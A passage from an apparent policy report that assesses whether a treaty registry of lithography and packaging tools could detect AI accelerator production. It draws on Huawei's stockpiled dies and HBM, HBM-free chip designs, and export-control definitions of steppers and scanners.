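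TSMC has also been shortening its schedules. TrendForce describes packaging plants that had to reach full output within a year, and sometimes within nine months. TSMC now orders equipment while a packaging process is still in development, and adjusts the tools later. An eight-month delivery takes up nearly all of a nine-month schedule, even if every toolmaker delivers on time.

The delays extend well beyond packaging. Chen (2026) reported in *Samsung, SK Hynix race to secure chipmaking tools* that delivery times for key machines had as much as doubled and that the two memory makers were considering ordering sooner. An August analysis on the Chinese site Huxiu describes a Korean company that supplies both front-end and packaging tools to TSMC and Micron. The company's delivery time had risen from three or four months to between six and eight, and some products took more than a year. Rißka,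 in *Fabrikausrüstung*, reported waits of up to 24 months for some machines and accessories.

Much of the delay comes from parts. 金融界's *韩国半导体零部件供应严重短缺、交货周期拉长 有设备商或要等40个月* (2026) relays a Korean report about two toolmakers. One makes deposition machines, which coat wafers with thin films, and its parts now take ten months to arrive instead of four. The other makes laser-processing machines and may have to wait up to 40 months for key parts from Japan. It offered to pay extra for faster delivery, but its supplier had no spare capacity, so paying more does not always end a shortage quickly. The Korean report does not mention lithography, but steppers could run into the same problem if a maker of lenses or stages fell behind.

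Buildings are another constraint. DIGITIMES's *傳2027年CoWoS月產能至少20萬片 設備廠苦等台積訂單分配完畢* (2026) says that construction crews at almost all of TSMC's new plants were working around the clock in shifts. According to TrendForce's *TSMC Equipment Demand Reportedly Jumps 90% in Just Over Half a Year* (2026), TSMC was building 13 plants in Taiwan and five or six elsewhere, compared with four or five at a time in the past. These include front-end fabs, which compete with packaging plants for builders, cleanroom equipment and skilled staff. In DRAM, the association of Japanese equipment makers, SEAJ (2026), attributes slow capacity growth to a shortage of facilities and utilities, and a memory maker can't use another stepper until it has a finished cleanroom.

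Other shortages are in materials. TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) reports that the CoWoS shortage had spread to production equipment, substrates and packaging materials. Nvidia secured supplies early, including T-glass, a glass fibre that stiffens substrates. Google was slower to secure some components, and the resulting shortages held back its products. In September, the chairman of Unimicron, a Taiwanese substrate maker, also described severe limits on capacity and said the industry depended on small and medium-sized Japanese companies for important substrate tools and materials.

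### Whether anyone has reported a shortage of steppers

No maker or customer appears to have said publicly that a lack of packaging steppers is limiting output. The closest claim is the report in the Japanese magazine FACTA that a Canon product held up TSMC's expansion in 2024.

That report is plausible. TSMC's CoWoS capacity grew by roughly 23,000 wafers a month that year. This would have required only about six to twelve of the slower steppers, but even a dozen machines can arrive late if the factory that makes them is full. Fan reports in *Canon builds first fab in 20 years to chase back-end boom* that Canon had not built a new lithography plant since 2004, and the new one opened only in July 2025. Lithography may therefore have been one of the limits on packaging in 2024, but a single magazine report isn't enough to show that it was the main one.

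Canon's forecasts for 2026 are harder to interpret. In its *First Quarter 2026 Results* (2026), Canon planned to sell 169 i-line machines that year. It cut the figure to 157 in its second-quarter results, after selling 34 in the first quarter and 31 in the second. Customers may have postponed orders, or Canon may have been unable to build the machines quickly enough. Canon has said it urgently needs more factory capacity, which fits the second explanation and is the best current evidence against the view that steppers are easy to get. But the forecast covers every use of i-line machines, and in April the company singled out investment by memory makers without mentioning packaging.

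Other makers give little sign of a surge in demand for packaging tools. Nikon (2026) expected its earnings growth over the short to medium term to come mainly from front-end machines, even after it received the first order for its packaging tool. Fouquet's October remarks on ASML's capacity were about EUV and immersion machines.

Tom's Hardware's earlier claim that old front-end steppers limit output in packaging plants may also be true, but it concerns individual machines. A plant with slow steppers can buy more of them, or replace four with one of ASML's scanners if one is available, provided it has the money and floor space. Nothing about lithography itself would prevent this.

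### Bonders, etchers and other packaging equipment

If steppers are a poor chokepoint, a treaty body might do better to register another machine on the same packaging line. A good candidate would have few makers and no easy substitute, and accelerator production would need it in large numbers.

Bonders meet the last of these conditions best. A stepper prints many dies in one exposure, but a typical bonder places dies one by one. If a bonder takes ten seconds for each memory die in an HBM stack, it could bond about 2.5 million dies in a year of 6,912 productive hours. The 96 million dies in a million accelerators would then require about 39 bonders. Ten seconds is a guess, but five seconds would still mean about 19 bonders, and twenty would mean about 77, compared with two or three slower steppers for the same memory.

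The supply of bonders is fairly concentrated but becoming less so. Hanmi Semiconductor of South Korea was long SK hynix's dominant supplier of thermocompression bonders, which press dies together with heat. Its rivals now include Hanwha Semitech and ASMPT. The Dutch company Besi leads in hybrid bonding, according to Hsiao's *ASML patents point to a hybrid bonder* (2026). Patent filings suggest that ASML is developing a competing machine, and several other front-end toolmakers are pursuing the same market. Chiang and Wang describe similar plans at a Canon subsidiary in *Canon Machinery targets 2026 launch for hybrid bonding tools*. A registry of hybrid bonders would also miss most current memory, because leading HBM still uses micro-bumps.

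Deep etchers and copper-plating machines are weaker candidates because the big American and Japanese toolmakers sell both, and Chinese companies make them too. Temporary bonders, which attach a wafer to a carrier before thinning, come from fewer specialists, including EV Group and SUSS, but the process is not especially hard to copy.

Grinders and testers may be the best chokepoints among the machines. DISCO of Japan makes most of the machines that thin and cut wafers. Advantest of Japan and Teradyne of the United States dominate the market for testers of advanced chips, and testing is one of the few steps where TSMC has publicly named a shortage of equipment. But grinders and testers also process chips other than accelerators, such as phone chips, so a registry would have to track many machines with no connection to AI.

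The table compares the main classes of machine. Its concentration entries are rough judgements based on who sells the machines, because comparable market shares are not available for every class.

| Equipment | Some of the main makers | Concentration of supply | Specific shortage reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging steppers and scanners | Canon, ASML, Onto Innovation, Veeco, SMEE | Moderate, with Canon possibly dominant for AI | One magazine report, for 2024 |
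| Thermocompression bonders | Hanmi, Hanwha Semitech, ASMPT | Fairly high, but falling | None in the reports above |
| Hybrid bonders | Besi, with others entering | High, but falling | None in the reports above |
| Deep silicon etchers | Lam Research, Applied Materials, Tokyo Electron, AMEC | Moderate | None in the reports above |
| Copper-plating machines | Lam Research, Applied Materials, ACM Research | Moderate | None in the reports above |
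| Temporary bonders | EV Group, SUSS, Tokyo Electron | Fairly high | None in the reports above |
| Grinders and dicing machines | DISCO, Tokyo Seimitsu | High | None in the reports above |
| Testers | Advantest, Teradyne | High | Yes, by TSMC in July 2026 |

A lack of reports is weak evidence, because companies seldom name the machine that is delaying them. The general delays in 2026 probably affected several of these classes.

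Some materials have even fewer suppliers than any of these machines. Ajinomoto, a Japanese food company, makes nearly all of the insulating film in advanced substrates, and Nittobo, also Japanese, makes most of the T-glass. A tool registry couldn't list the film or the glass, because a plant uses them up. A treaty body could instead ask the suppliers to declare their shipments.

### Consequences of a small tool count

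If three to seven slower steppers can support a million accelerators a year, each stepper supports roughly 140,000 to 330,000. Finding a single undeclared stepper could therefore expose a large operation, which is an argument for including packaging tools in the registry.

But a violator would need very few machines. A secret programme making 100,000 accelerators a year would use one slower stepper for 30 to 70 per cent of its productive hours. It might buy two or three so that a breakdown would not stop the line, or to print memory and interposers in different places. That would be a small purchase compared with Canon's yearly sales, and one of ASML's faster scanners could do the same work in less than a fifth of its time.

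A nearly complete registry would still leave room for this. If the world had 2,500 i-line machines from Canon, the illustrative figure used earlier, and inspectors missed one per cent of them, the missing 25 could support between 3.5 and 9 million accelerators a year. The violator would still need logic dies, memory, bonders and a plant, any of which might run short or attract attention first. Each EUV machine is just as productive, but a single company keeps track of them, so a complete list is at least possible.

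A limit on the number of steppers would also be easy to get around legally. TSMC could replace 33 slower machines with 8 faster ones and lose no output. To limit production this way, a treaty would have to count wafers per hour at a stated dose and revise the figure whenever an owner upgraded a machine. Even then, the limit would have no effect until it was tight enough to make lithography the slowest step in the plant.

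## What each kind of registry would fail to see

A registry of front-end scanners would miss accelerators assembled from dies that already existed when the treaty began, so the fifth premise is partly true. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, appears to have made most of its 2025 accelerators from such dies. But the premise is wrong about a country that prints new dies on secret scanners, because the registry is meant to find those scanners. Some accelerators also need so little packaging-stage lithography that adding packaging tools to the registry would hardly help.

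### Where a violator's dies could come from

Suppose a country tries to exceed a treaty limit on accelerator production by printing both the logic and the memory on undeclared front-end scanners. A complete registry of front-end scanners already covers this violation. Inspectors can compare the country's declarations with the makers' sales and service records, and failing to declare a scanner is a breach whatever the scanner prints. A list of packaging tools would only give inspectors a second chance to notice the same programme. The front-end registry does have to include immersion scanners, because SMIC, China's leading foundry, uses them to make 7-nanometre chips. A registry of EUV machines alone would cover none of the scanners that print SMIC's logic dies.

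Diversion from a declared fab is harder to catch, because every scanner involved is on the list and in its proper place. The quantities can also be small. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives figures for Huawei's Ascend 910C, which contains two logic dies. A wafer holds about 80 of these dies, of which about 16 worked when SMIC made them in early 2025. About 75 per cent of 910Cs survived packaging. At those rates, 100,000 accelerators would take about 267,000 good dies, or 16,700 wafers. SMIC was aiming for 50,000 7-nanometre wafers a month by the end of 2025, so this would be less than 3 per cent of a year's output at that rate.

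Counting scanners would not expose a discrepancy that small. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) estimates that Chinese companies bought about 90 immersion scanners in 2024 alone, enough for several million 7-nanometre wafers, while SMIC's target is 600,000 a year. Many of the scanners print other chips, and other equipment can limit a fab's output. According to CSIS, SMIC had enough immersion scanners in December 2024 for 85,000 wafers a month across its two advanced fabs, but made only about 20,000 7-nanometre wafers because it was short of American tools for etching, deposition and inspection. It then obtained stockpiled tools from three other Chinese sites, including a Huawei fab. The transfer was meant to more than double SMIC's 7-nanometre output, but a registry of lithography machines would have shown no change.

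A country can also stockpile dies before the treaty takes effect. Even perfect records of every scanner and its output would then start too late to include those dies. The remaining work would be at the packaging stage, and Huawei's recent production shows how much can be left for that stage.

### Huawei's stock of logic dies

The physical evidence that Huawei used foreign parts is good. The technology site Notebookcheck reported that engineers who took apart a 910C found logic dies from TSMC and HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix. TSMC replied that the die was the same one the engineers had analysed in October 2024, and that the company had since stopped making and selling such chips.

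The size of the stock is less certain. Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million Ascend dies for Huawei's shell companies. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) puts the number at over 2.9 million. AEI's account cites Patel and colleagues, so it is not a third estimate.

Epoch AI's study of Huawei's production values the wafers at roughly $500 million. Assuming each wafer cost $10,000, Huawei received about 50,000, with room for about 4 million dies. To produce the two published totals, between 50 and 73 per cent of those dies would have had to work. That is plausible, since CSIS gives a yield of about 42 per cent for Nvidia's chips when the company moved to TSMC's 7-nanometre process in 2020. Those chips were larger, so each was more likely to contain a defect.

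The figure of 800,000 Ascends shipped in 2025 is uncertain. AEI took it from a *Wall Street Journal* article published in April of that year, so it must have been partly a forecast. Patel and colleagues' figure of 805,000 dates from September. Epoch AI's later estimate is also 800,000, but Huawei has not published a count.

AEI's claim that most of these accelerators used TSMC dies fits the numbers. Patel and colleagues expected 653,000 of the 2025 units to be 910Cs and nearly all the rest to be single-die 910Bs. These units needed about 1.5 million dies, or 1.9 million if a quarter failed in packaging. Huawei had already used at least half a million dies in 2024. If the larger estimate of the TSMC stock is right, it could have supplied nearly all the dies for both years. If the smaller estimate is right, SMIC would have had to supply a substantial share.

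### The stock of memory

Samsung sent 11.4 million stacks of HBM directly to China, according to Patel and colleagues, 7 million of them in the month between the announcement of US controls on 2 December 2024 and the deadline for full compliance. They put the total from all suppliers at 13 million. Epoch AI gives the same estimate for Samsung's December shipments and values them at about $1.4 billion. It also uses the 13 million total, a match so close that the figure probably comes from the same source.

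CSIS notes that news of the planned controls leaked in August 2024, four months before they took effect, so Huawei had plenty of warning. Governments might negotiate a treaty on accelerators in public for years, which would leave much more time to buy parts legally.

Each 910C uses two logic dies and eight stacks of memory, so whichever ran out first would limit how many Huawei could assemble. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei received 80 per cent of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million. With 75 per cent of packages surviving, that is enough for 975,000 accelerators. The dies were enough for 750,000 to 1.09 million, so the two stocks were fairly well matched, and Huawei could have made between 750,000 and 975,000 complete accelerators. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, reportedly found that a 910C delivers about 60 per cent of an Nvidia H100's performance when running a finished model.

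After the stockpiling ended, none of that output would need a front-end scanner for logic or memory. By the previous section's estimate, one or two slow steppers could print the interposers. This is the strongest argument for adding packaging tools to a registry, because those steppers might be the only lithography machines still involved.

However, a stockpile could also include finished interposers. The remaining work would then be mostly bonding, moulding and testing, with perhaps one more layer of bumps to print. A country that stockpiled complete accelerators would need no lithography at all. But a stockpile has to contain every part of the design, which may be more than processors and memory. The original Ascend 910, for instance, also had a separate input/output die, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. The article accepts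 the account of the stockpiling but disputes some of its details.

### Where Huawei's accelerators were packaged

There is little public evidence of who packaged Huawei's Ascend chips. *The Chip Packaging IP That Export Controls Cannot Reach* (Wilcox, 2026) examines Tongfu Microelectronics, a large Chinese OSAT that in 2016 bought an 85 per cent stake in AMD's two packaging plants, in Suzhou and Penang, Malaysia. A Tongfu filing from that year names Huawei's chip-design subsidiary, HiSilicon, as an important customer. But the filing predates the Ascend line, and Tongfu has declined to tell investors whether the Penang plant packages Ascends.

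A packaging registry would not show whether Tongfu's plants were working on Ascends or on AMD's processors. The plants are well known, and their steppers would presumably be listed in either case. To find out, inspectors would need the plants' production records or access to the packages. A tool registry would be more useful if Huawei had set up a secret line of its own, but nothing published so far suggests that it did.

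### Which part ran short

AEI says that logic, memory and packaging each limit China's production of AI chips. It considers logic fabrication the most consequential and the hardest to replicate, because it relies on hundreds of suppliers and on lithography machines that come almost entirely from one company. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) says that US rules bar Chinese designers from using foreign fabs for advanced AI chips, so all new logic has to come from fabs inside China.

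That is a good argument about chokepoints, but it doesn't show that logic was the bottleneck in any particular year, and the evidence for 2025 mostly points to memory. Patel and colleagues calculate that with enough HBM for every logic die, Huawei could have made 1.175 million Ascends that year, about 46 per cent more than they expected it to make. They also point out that in trade talks Beijing asked Washington to relax its controls on HBM but did not ask for access to TSMC or for lithography tools, and a government would probably ask first for what it needed most.

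Patel and colleagues had expected China to run out of foreign HBM by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI's figures imply that Huawei still had some left. Huawei's 10.4 million stacks held about 166 million gigabytes. By Epoch AI's count, production up to the end of 2025 used about 122 million, including what was lost to failed packages. The remaining 45 million or so would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. Epoch AI raises this to 430,000 because it thinks Huawei used smuggled memory in 2025 and saved part of its stock. If Epoch AI is right, Huawei either held memory back for 2026 or ran into some other limit first.

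Packaging may limit the supply of computing power. Wilcox cites a March 2026 Chinese securities report that expected packaging and testing to set the upper limit. Securities firms have an incentive to make industries look promising, so this is weak evidence by itself. But Huawei lost a quarter of all 910Cs in packaging, and raising the survival rate from 75 to 90 per cent would have given it a fifth more accelerators from the same dies and memory.

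The evidence of a memory shortage is stronger for 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) summarises a Reuters report that Huawei raised the price of its new Ascend 950DT by 20 to 50 per cent in two months, to above 250,000 yuan (about $37,000). Cambricon, a rival designer, raised the price of its next chip by 20 to 30 per cent. Reuters' sources blamed the cost of HBM.

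Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, only 240,000 of them with Chinese HBM. Another 430,000 will draw on the old stock, 80,000 will use newly smuggled HBM, and 750,000 will use a different kind of memory. So about a third of the year's output will depend on memory printed on scanners outside China. Epoch AI acknowledges that its smuggling estimate is speculative, because it infers the quantity from unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue.

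Even the Chinese share is uncertain. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, reported in November that no Chinese maker was yet producing HBM in volume, and that Huawei was shipping HBM without naming its source. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the memory came from new Chinese dies, old stock or foreign factories, and each would point to a different gap in a registry.

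The 2026 target that AEI reports gives some support to its view. Huawei aimed for 1.6 million logic dies, enough for at most 800,000 accelerators with two dies each. Epoch AI's 1.5 million accelerators would need about 3 million dies, and leftover TSMC dies could supply only part of the difference. If 1.6 million was the most SMIC could make, logic would limit production before memory did. But Huawei more likely set the target with its memory supply in mind. Patel and colleagues think SMIC could print several million Ascend dies a year by giving them more of its capacity, and AEI itself says China's scanners can almost certainly meet the target.

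Logic probably matters more over a longer period. Huawei can't replace its stock of TSMC dies unless it finds another way to use a foreign fab, while Epoch AI expects Chinese HBM production to grow quickly until 2030. The front-end registry would therefore become steadily more valuable over a ten-year treaty as the old dies ran out.

### Accelerators without HBM

Some designs avoid HBM and the finely wired interposer it normally needs. A registry that lists only packaging tools could miss them. A combined registry would miss them mainly if their logic dies were stockpiled or diverted, because those dies still come from front-end scanners, which it also lists.

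A stock of ordinary accelerator dies would do little to help a country avoid HBM, because the circuits that connect a die to its memory work only with certain kinds of memory. Even a die designed for one kind of HBM may not work with another. Epoch AI thinks Huawei is using its old Samsung HBM stacks in the 910C because they don't fit the 950DT. The country would have to design its dies for another kind of memory before stockpiling them.

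Alternatives to HBM include GDDR, the memory on graphics cards, and LPDDR, which is common in phones and laptops. Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell uses GDDR7 chips mounted around the processor on a circuit board. Huawei's Ascend 950PR has 128 gigabytes of a memory that Epoch AI thinks is close to LPDDR, partly because a purported photograph shows the memory too far from the processor to be HBM. However, Huawei describes HiBL 1.0, the memory it designed for this kind of work, as high-bandwidth memory, according to 每经网's *华为定制HBM方案曝光* (2026). A treaty that relied on makers' labels could therefore classify the same chip as either using HBM or not using it.

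The main sacrifice is bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can read its memory. When a language model writes, it produces one token (a short piece of text) at a time, and for each one the chip has to read all the model weights it is using. If a chip holds 80 gigabytes of weights, the most it can do for a single user is:

tokens per second = bandwidth ÷ 80 gigabytes

The 950PR and the RTX Pro 6000 can both read 1.6 terabytes a second from memory, enough for 20 tokens a second. The 950DT reads 4 terabytes a second and reaches 50 tokens, and Nvidia's B300 reads 8 terabytes and reaches 100. Serving many users at once produces more tokens from each read of the model, but the chip also has to read a separate record of each user's conversation.

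Memory bandwidth matters less when a model is processing a prompt, because the chip does many calculations with each weight it reads. Huawei designed the 950PR for this stage and is saving its scarce HBM for the 950DT. Patel and colleagues argued in 2025 that GDDR and LPDDR were unsuitable for serving leading language models at scale and for modern reinforcement learning, in which a model generates a lot of text as it trains. The 950PR shows that a designer can move a large part of the work away from HBM, though it doesn't refute their argument, since other chips can generate the text.

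The loss is also smaller for a slow processor. The 950PR can do 2,000 trillion low-precision operations a second, or 1,250 for each byte it reads. The B300 does nearly 1,700 per byte, so it is more likely to be idle for lack of data. A country limited to older logic would therefore lose less by avoiding HBM than Nvidia would, though it would need five 950PRs to match the bandwidth of one B300 and about seven to match its arithmetic speed.

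Training also depends on how fast chips exchange data. The RTX Pro 6000 lacks Nvidia's fast chip-to-chip links and relies on a standard connection of about 64 gigabytes a second in each direction, compared with 900 for a Blackwell chip in one of Nvidia's large racks. A large training run on such cards would spend much more time on communication. Huawei advertises much faster links for the Ascend 950 series, so the slow connection doesn't come from the choice of memory.

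Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 950PR accounts for half of the Ascend chips made in 2026 and about 43 per cent of their computing power. A treaty that monitored only HBM would miss every 950PR. It is unclear whether a packaging registry would cover them, because the 950PR contains two processor dies and Huawei hasn't published how it connects them.

### Organic substrates and on-chip memory

A single large processor needs no interposer; the RTX Pro 6000's die, for example, sits directly on an organic substrate. Its maker still has to pattern the bumps under the die, but they are coarse enough for a mask aligner. Makers of phone and PC processors use similar bumps, so a registry that covered bump patterning would have to include much of the ordinary chip industry.

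HBM is difficult to connect through an ordinary substrate because there is too little room for the wires. With lines and gaps of about 10 micrometres each, one layer fits 50 wires per millimetre, or 550 along the 11-millimetre edge of a memory stack. HBM4 has 2,048 data connections, so the designer would need at least four layers for the data alone, and more to shield the signals from one another. A redistribution layer with 2-micrometre lines and gaps fits 2,750 wires along the same edge, but printing it requires a packaging stepper. Without fine wiring, a designer therefore usually can't use HBM.

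Other designs keep the model in SRAM, a fast memory printed on the logic die itself. The first processor from Groq, an American chip company, has 230 megabytes of SRAM and can read it at up to 80 terabytes a second, ten times the B300's bandwidth. But each chip holds so little that a model with 70 billion weights of one byte each would fill about 300 of them. The chips are built to run finished models and are poorly suited to training, which needs several times as much memory per weight. GlobalFoundries made the processor in a 14-nanometre process, so a registry of EUV machines alone would miss it.

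Cerebras, another American company, does not cut the wafer into separate chips. Its WSE-3 processor is a single piece of silicon of about 46,000 square millimetres, with 44 gigabytes of SRAM and a memory bandwidth of 21,000 terabytes a second. The wires between neighbouring fields are printed in the front end, so the processor needs no interposer. Unlike Groq's chip, it can train large models, but only by bringing in the weights from external memory one layer at a time. TSMC makes it in a 5-nanometre process that uses EUV, so even the narrowest front-end registry would cover the machines that print it.

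| Chip | Memory | Bandwidth (terabytes a second) | Interposer or similar fine wiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | 288 GB of HBM | 8 | Yes |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 144 GB of HBM | 4 | Probably |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 128 GB, probably similar to LPDDR | 1.6 | Unclear |
| Nvidia RTX Pro 6000 | 96 GB of GDDR7 | 1.6 | No |
| Groq's first processor | 0.23 GB of SRAM | 80 | No |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 44 GB of SRAM | 21,000 | No |

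### Hybrid bonding

Hybrid bonding could create a different gap in a packaging registry without reducing bandwidth. It replaces bumps with copper pads, which a wafer fab can pattern as part of the chip's top layer of wiring. In that case, a list of steppers used for bumps would omit the machines that print the pads, but a registry of all front-end scanners would include them.

Huawei is working on such a memory. Its paper for a chip conference in February 2027 describes a stack of five bonded wafers with built-in memory controllers and 4,096 data connections, twice as many as HBM4. IT之家's *华为将在ISSCC 2027展示五层混合键合HBM、逻辑芯片3D堆叠等先进技术* (2026) lists another Huawei paper, on a phone processor that uses hybrid bonding to stack logic. Epoch AI doesn't expect an Ascend with stacked logic until 2030.

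The difficulty is low yield, because a plant that bonds whole wafers can't remove the bad dies first. If 90 per cent of the dies on each wafer worked, only 59 per cent of five-layer stacks would consist entirely of good ones (0.9 to the fifth power), before counting any bonding errors. Yields would be lower for large processors. Epoch AI calculates that a defect rate that ruins 30 per cent of phone chips would ruin 88 per cent of 800-square-millimetre dies, so only about 1 per cent of stacks of two such dies would work.

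The leading memory makers feel less urgency to adopt hybrid bonding. SK hynix plans to wait until HBM5 and to keep its present method through Nvidia's Rubin generation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026*. China has more reason to adopt hybrid bonding early, because most of the bonding and alignment tools are outside US export controls. Still, bumps will remain the normal way to connect HBM for the next few years.

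### Cases and registry scopes

The table assumes that each registry is accurate and that inspectors have the makers' records. "Yes" means that the production would require an undeclared machine that the registry should contain. Each column also covers everything in the columns to its left.

| Case | EUV only | EUV and immersion | All front-end scanners | Packaging tools added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
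| New logic and memory from undeclared EUV machines | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New logic and memory from undeclared immersion scanners | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dies diverted from declared fabs, then packaged with HBM | No | No | Only if an undeclared older scanner prints the interposers | Only if the packaging line is undeclared |
| Stockpiled dies and HBM, new interposers | No | No | Only if an undeclared older scanner prints the interposers | Only if the packaging line is undeclared |
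| Stockpiled dies, HBM and interposers | No | No | No | Only if undeclared tools print the last bumps |
| Stockpiled finished accelerators | No | No | No | No |
| New wafer-scale processors at 5 nm, from undeclared scanners | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New SRAM-based processors at 14 nm, from undeclared scanners | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GDDR, LPDDR or SRAM designs using stockpiled or diverted dies | No | No | No | Only if undeclared tools print bumps or wiring |
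| Hybrid-bonded stacks of wafers diverted from declared fabs | No | No | Only if an undeclared scanner prints the pads | Only if an undeclared tool prints the pads or later layers |

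## Where a legal line between front-end and packaging tools could run

If a treaty's registry is to include packaging tools, owners need a definition that makes clear which machines they must declare, and no single property provides one. Resolution and wavelength are easy to check, but any limit loose enough to include packaging steppers also includes most older machines that print chips. Intended use and location fit the treaty's purpose better, but both can change while the machine stays the same.

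Export controls offer the longest record of governments trying to draw such lines. But export controls can stop a sale, while a registry mostly just requires that machines be recorded, so it can reasonably cover more of them.

### The limits in export controls

In December 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security rewrote much of the US list of chipmaking equipment in a rule titled *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*. The list now treats steppers and scanners at three levels.

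The strictest level covers machines that use light with a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres, which in practice means EUV. It also covers machines with longer wavelengths if they can resolve 45 nanometres or less and have an overlay error of at most 1.5 nanometres. Selling any of these machines to anyone in China requires a licence, unless the exporter is in an exempt allied country. The middle level has the same resolution limit but an overlay error between 1.5 and 2.4 nanometres, and whether a sale requires a licence depends on the buyer and the use. An older entry at the lowest level covers far coarser machines, but its restrictions apply to sales to only a few countries.

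The rule calculates resolution with the Rayleigh criterion, fixing k1 at the physical limit:

minimum resolvable feature size = 0.25 × λ / NA

The table applies this formula to several machines. The last column sets the constant to 0.35, the value long used by the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which some 40 countries coordinate export controls. *时隔24年，佳能再次推出ArF干式半导体光刻机新产品 以丰富产品阵容满足半导体制造多样化需求* (辛, 2026) gives the aperture of Canon's argon fluoride (ArF) scanner, which prints with 193-nanometre light but no water film.

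| Machine | Wavelength | Highest NA | Result with 0.25 | Result with 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion scanner | 193 nm | 1.35 | 36 nm | 50 nm |
| Canon's 2026 ArF scanner | 193 nm | 0.93 | 52 nm | 73 nm |
| Any KrF scanner without immersion | 248 nm | Below 1 | Above 62 nm | Above 87 nm |
| Canon FPA-3030i6 i-line stepper | 365 nm | 0.63 | 145 nm | 203 nm |
| ASML XT:260 packaging scanner | 365 nm | 0.35 | 261 nm | 365 nm |
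| Canon FPA-5520iV, LF2 option | 365 nm | 0.24 | 380 nm | 532 nm |

With the US constant, only immersion scanners have a calculated resolution below 45 nanometres. The XT:260's resolution is nearly six times that limit, and its overlay error of 35 nanometres is 23 times the strictest overlay limit. The Wassenaar list has the same limits of 193 nanometres for wavelength and 45 for resolution, but no overlay test. Its constant of 0.35 puts even immersion scanners outside the list, so whether it covers the machines that print China's 7-nanometre chips depends on a small change in a technical note.

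The Netherlands and Japan added immersion scanners to their national lists in 2023, and the Dutch government extended its control in 2024 to machines with looser overlay. I-line packaging scanners fall far outside both countries' limits.

### Resolution

A formula has one clear advantage over advertised resolution, which is that a maker can't change the result by advertising a cautious figure. A treaty could include ASML's and Canon's packaging tools by raising the limit from 45 to about 600 nanometres, but this would also bring in every front-end scanner and nearly every i-line stepper.

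Adding a lower limit to exclude front-end machines, so that the definition covered only results between, say, 200 and 600 nanometres, would fail because a machine that prints fine patterns can also print coarse ones. The FPA-3030i6, which Canon (2024) sells for small wafers, has an aperture that the operator can reduce from 0.63 to 0.30. The formula gives 145 nanometres at 0.63 and 304 at 0.30. An old i-line PAS 5500 with a similar lens would fall outside the definition at its highest aperture, yet its owner could move it to a packaging line and print interposers.

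Feature size has another weakness, which showed up in US rules on memory chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security used to define advanced DRAM by a half-pitch (half the distance between neighbouring lines) of 18 nanometres or less. It dropped this test in December 2024 because memory makers could pack in more bits by rearranging or stacking the cells, without printing finer lines. The new tests were a cell area below 0.0019 square micrometres or a density above 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre.

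SK hynix's 1a die has pitches of 44.5 and 39.5 nanometres, which give a cell area of about 0.00176 square micrometres, so it meets the new test. It would have been just outside the old limit if inspectors had measured its word lines, which have a half-pitch of almost 20 nanometres. Packaging also improves chips without finer lines, so a treaty that relied on resolution would miss those improvements too.

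The size of the exposure field separates new packaging tools from front-end machines better than resolution does. A standard scanner covers 858 square millimetres in one exposure, while the smallest field on Canon's packaging stepper is 1,768 square millimetres and the XT:260's is 3,432. Setting a minimum field of 1,500 square millimetres for packaging tools would exclude even Canon's FPA-6300ESW scanner, which exposes 1,393 square millimetres so that it can print a full-size camera sensor without stitching. But it would also exclude the ordinary steppers on which TSMC first stitched its interposers.

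### Wavelength

An inspector can determine a machine's wavelength from its light source. A limit of 400 nanometres would cover i-line, KrF, ArF and EUV machines. A limit that covered only i-line machines would miss some machines suited to packaging.

Canon's new KrF scanner, the FPA-6400ES6a, is one of them. *佳能发售KrF半导体光刻机“FPA-6400ES6a” 实现高生产率和业界高水平套刻精度* (辛, 2026) reports that the scanner can hold wafers that stacking or bonding has warped by up to 700 micrometres. It exposes 400 wafers an hour and has an overlay error of 4 nanometres. Most packaging layers don't need such accuracy, but hybrid bonding might justify it.

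A 400-nanometre limit also excludes tools that use longer wavelengths. Mercury lamps emit strongly at 405 and 436 nanometres as well as at 365, and some maskless tools use 405-nanometre lasers. A toolmaker could use light at 405 or 436 nanometres for coarse packaging layers and stay outside the definition.

The lowest level of the US list avoids this by using several alternative tests. A stepper or scanner qualifies if it uses light shorter than 400 nanometres or prints patterns smaller than 2.5 micrometres. A separate clause applies the same size limit to lasers that write directly on wafers, so it covers EV Group's maskless tool, which prints lines just under 2 micrometres wide. The list therefore already describes nearly every packaging stepper that works on wafers.

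Panel tools are a harder case because these clauses refer to wafers. Canon (2020) announced the FPA-8000iW, a stepper for large panels, and named data-centre processors among its uses. Nikon plans an April 2027 release for the DSP-110, a maskless tool that prints 1.5-micrometre lines on 72 panels an hour. On a strict reading, neither is a machine for wafer production. A treaty could close this gap by referring to any substrate. Its drafters would also have to decide whether to cover mask aligners, which the US entry for steppers and scanners expressly excludes.

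The breadth of the US entry has had little effect on packaging. In December 2024 the bureau included the entry in a stronger control on foreign-made equipment going to certain Chinese companies, but it generally exempted exports from a group of allied countries. According to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, the group includes Japan and most of the European Union, where most makers of packaging lithography tools are based.

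### Intended use

If the treaty defined tools by their use, ASML's XT:260 would have to be registered when installed in a packaging plant but not in a sensor, display or photonics factory. The registry would therefore depend on what each buyer declared.

The declaration would also have to stay true for decades. US law treats a change in a machine's use within a country as a transfer that may need a licence, and a treaty could require owners to report such a change. But moving a PAS 5500 from a chip line to a packaging line creates no sales record, so inspectors would have to rely on the owner's report.

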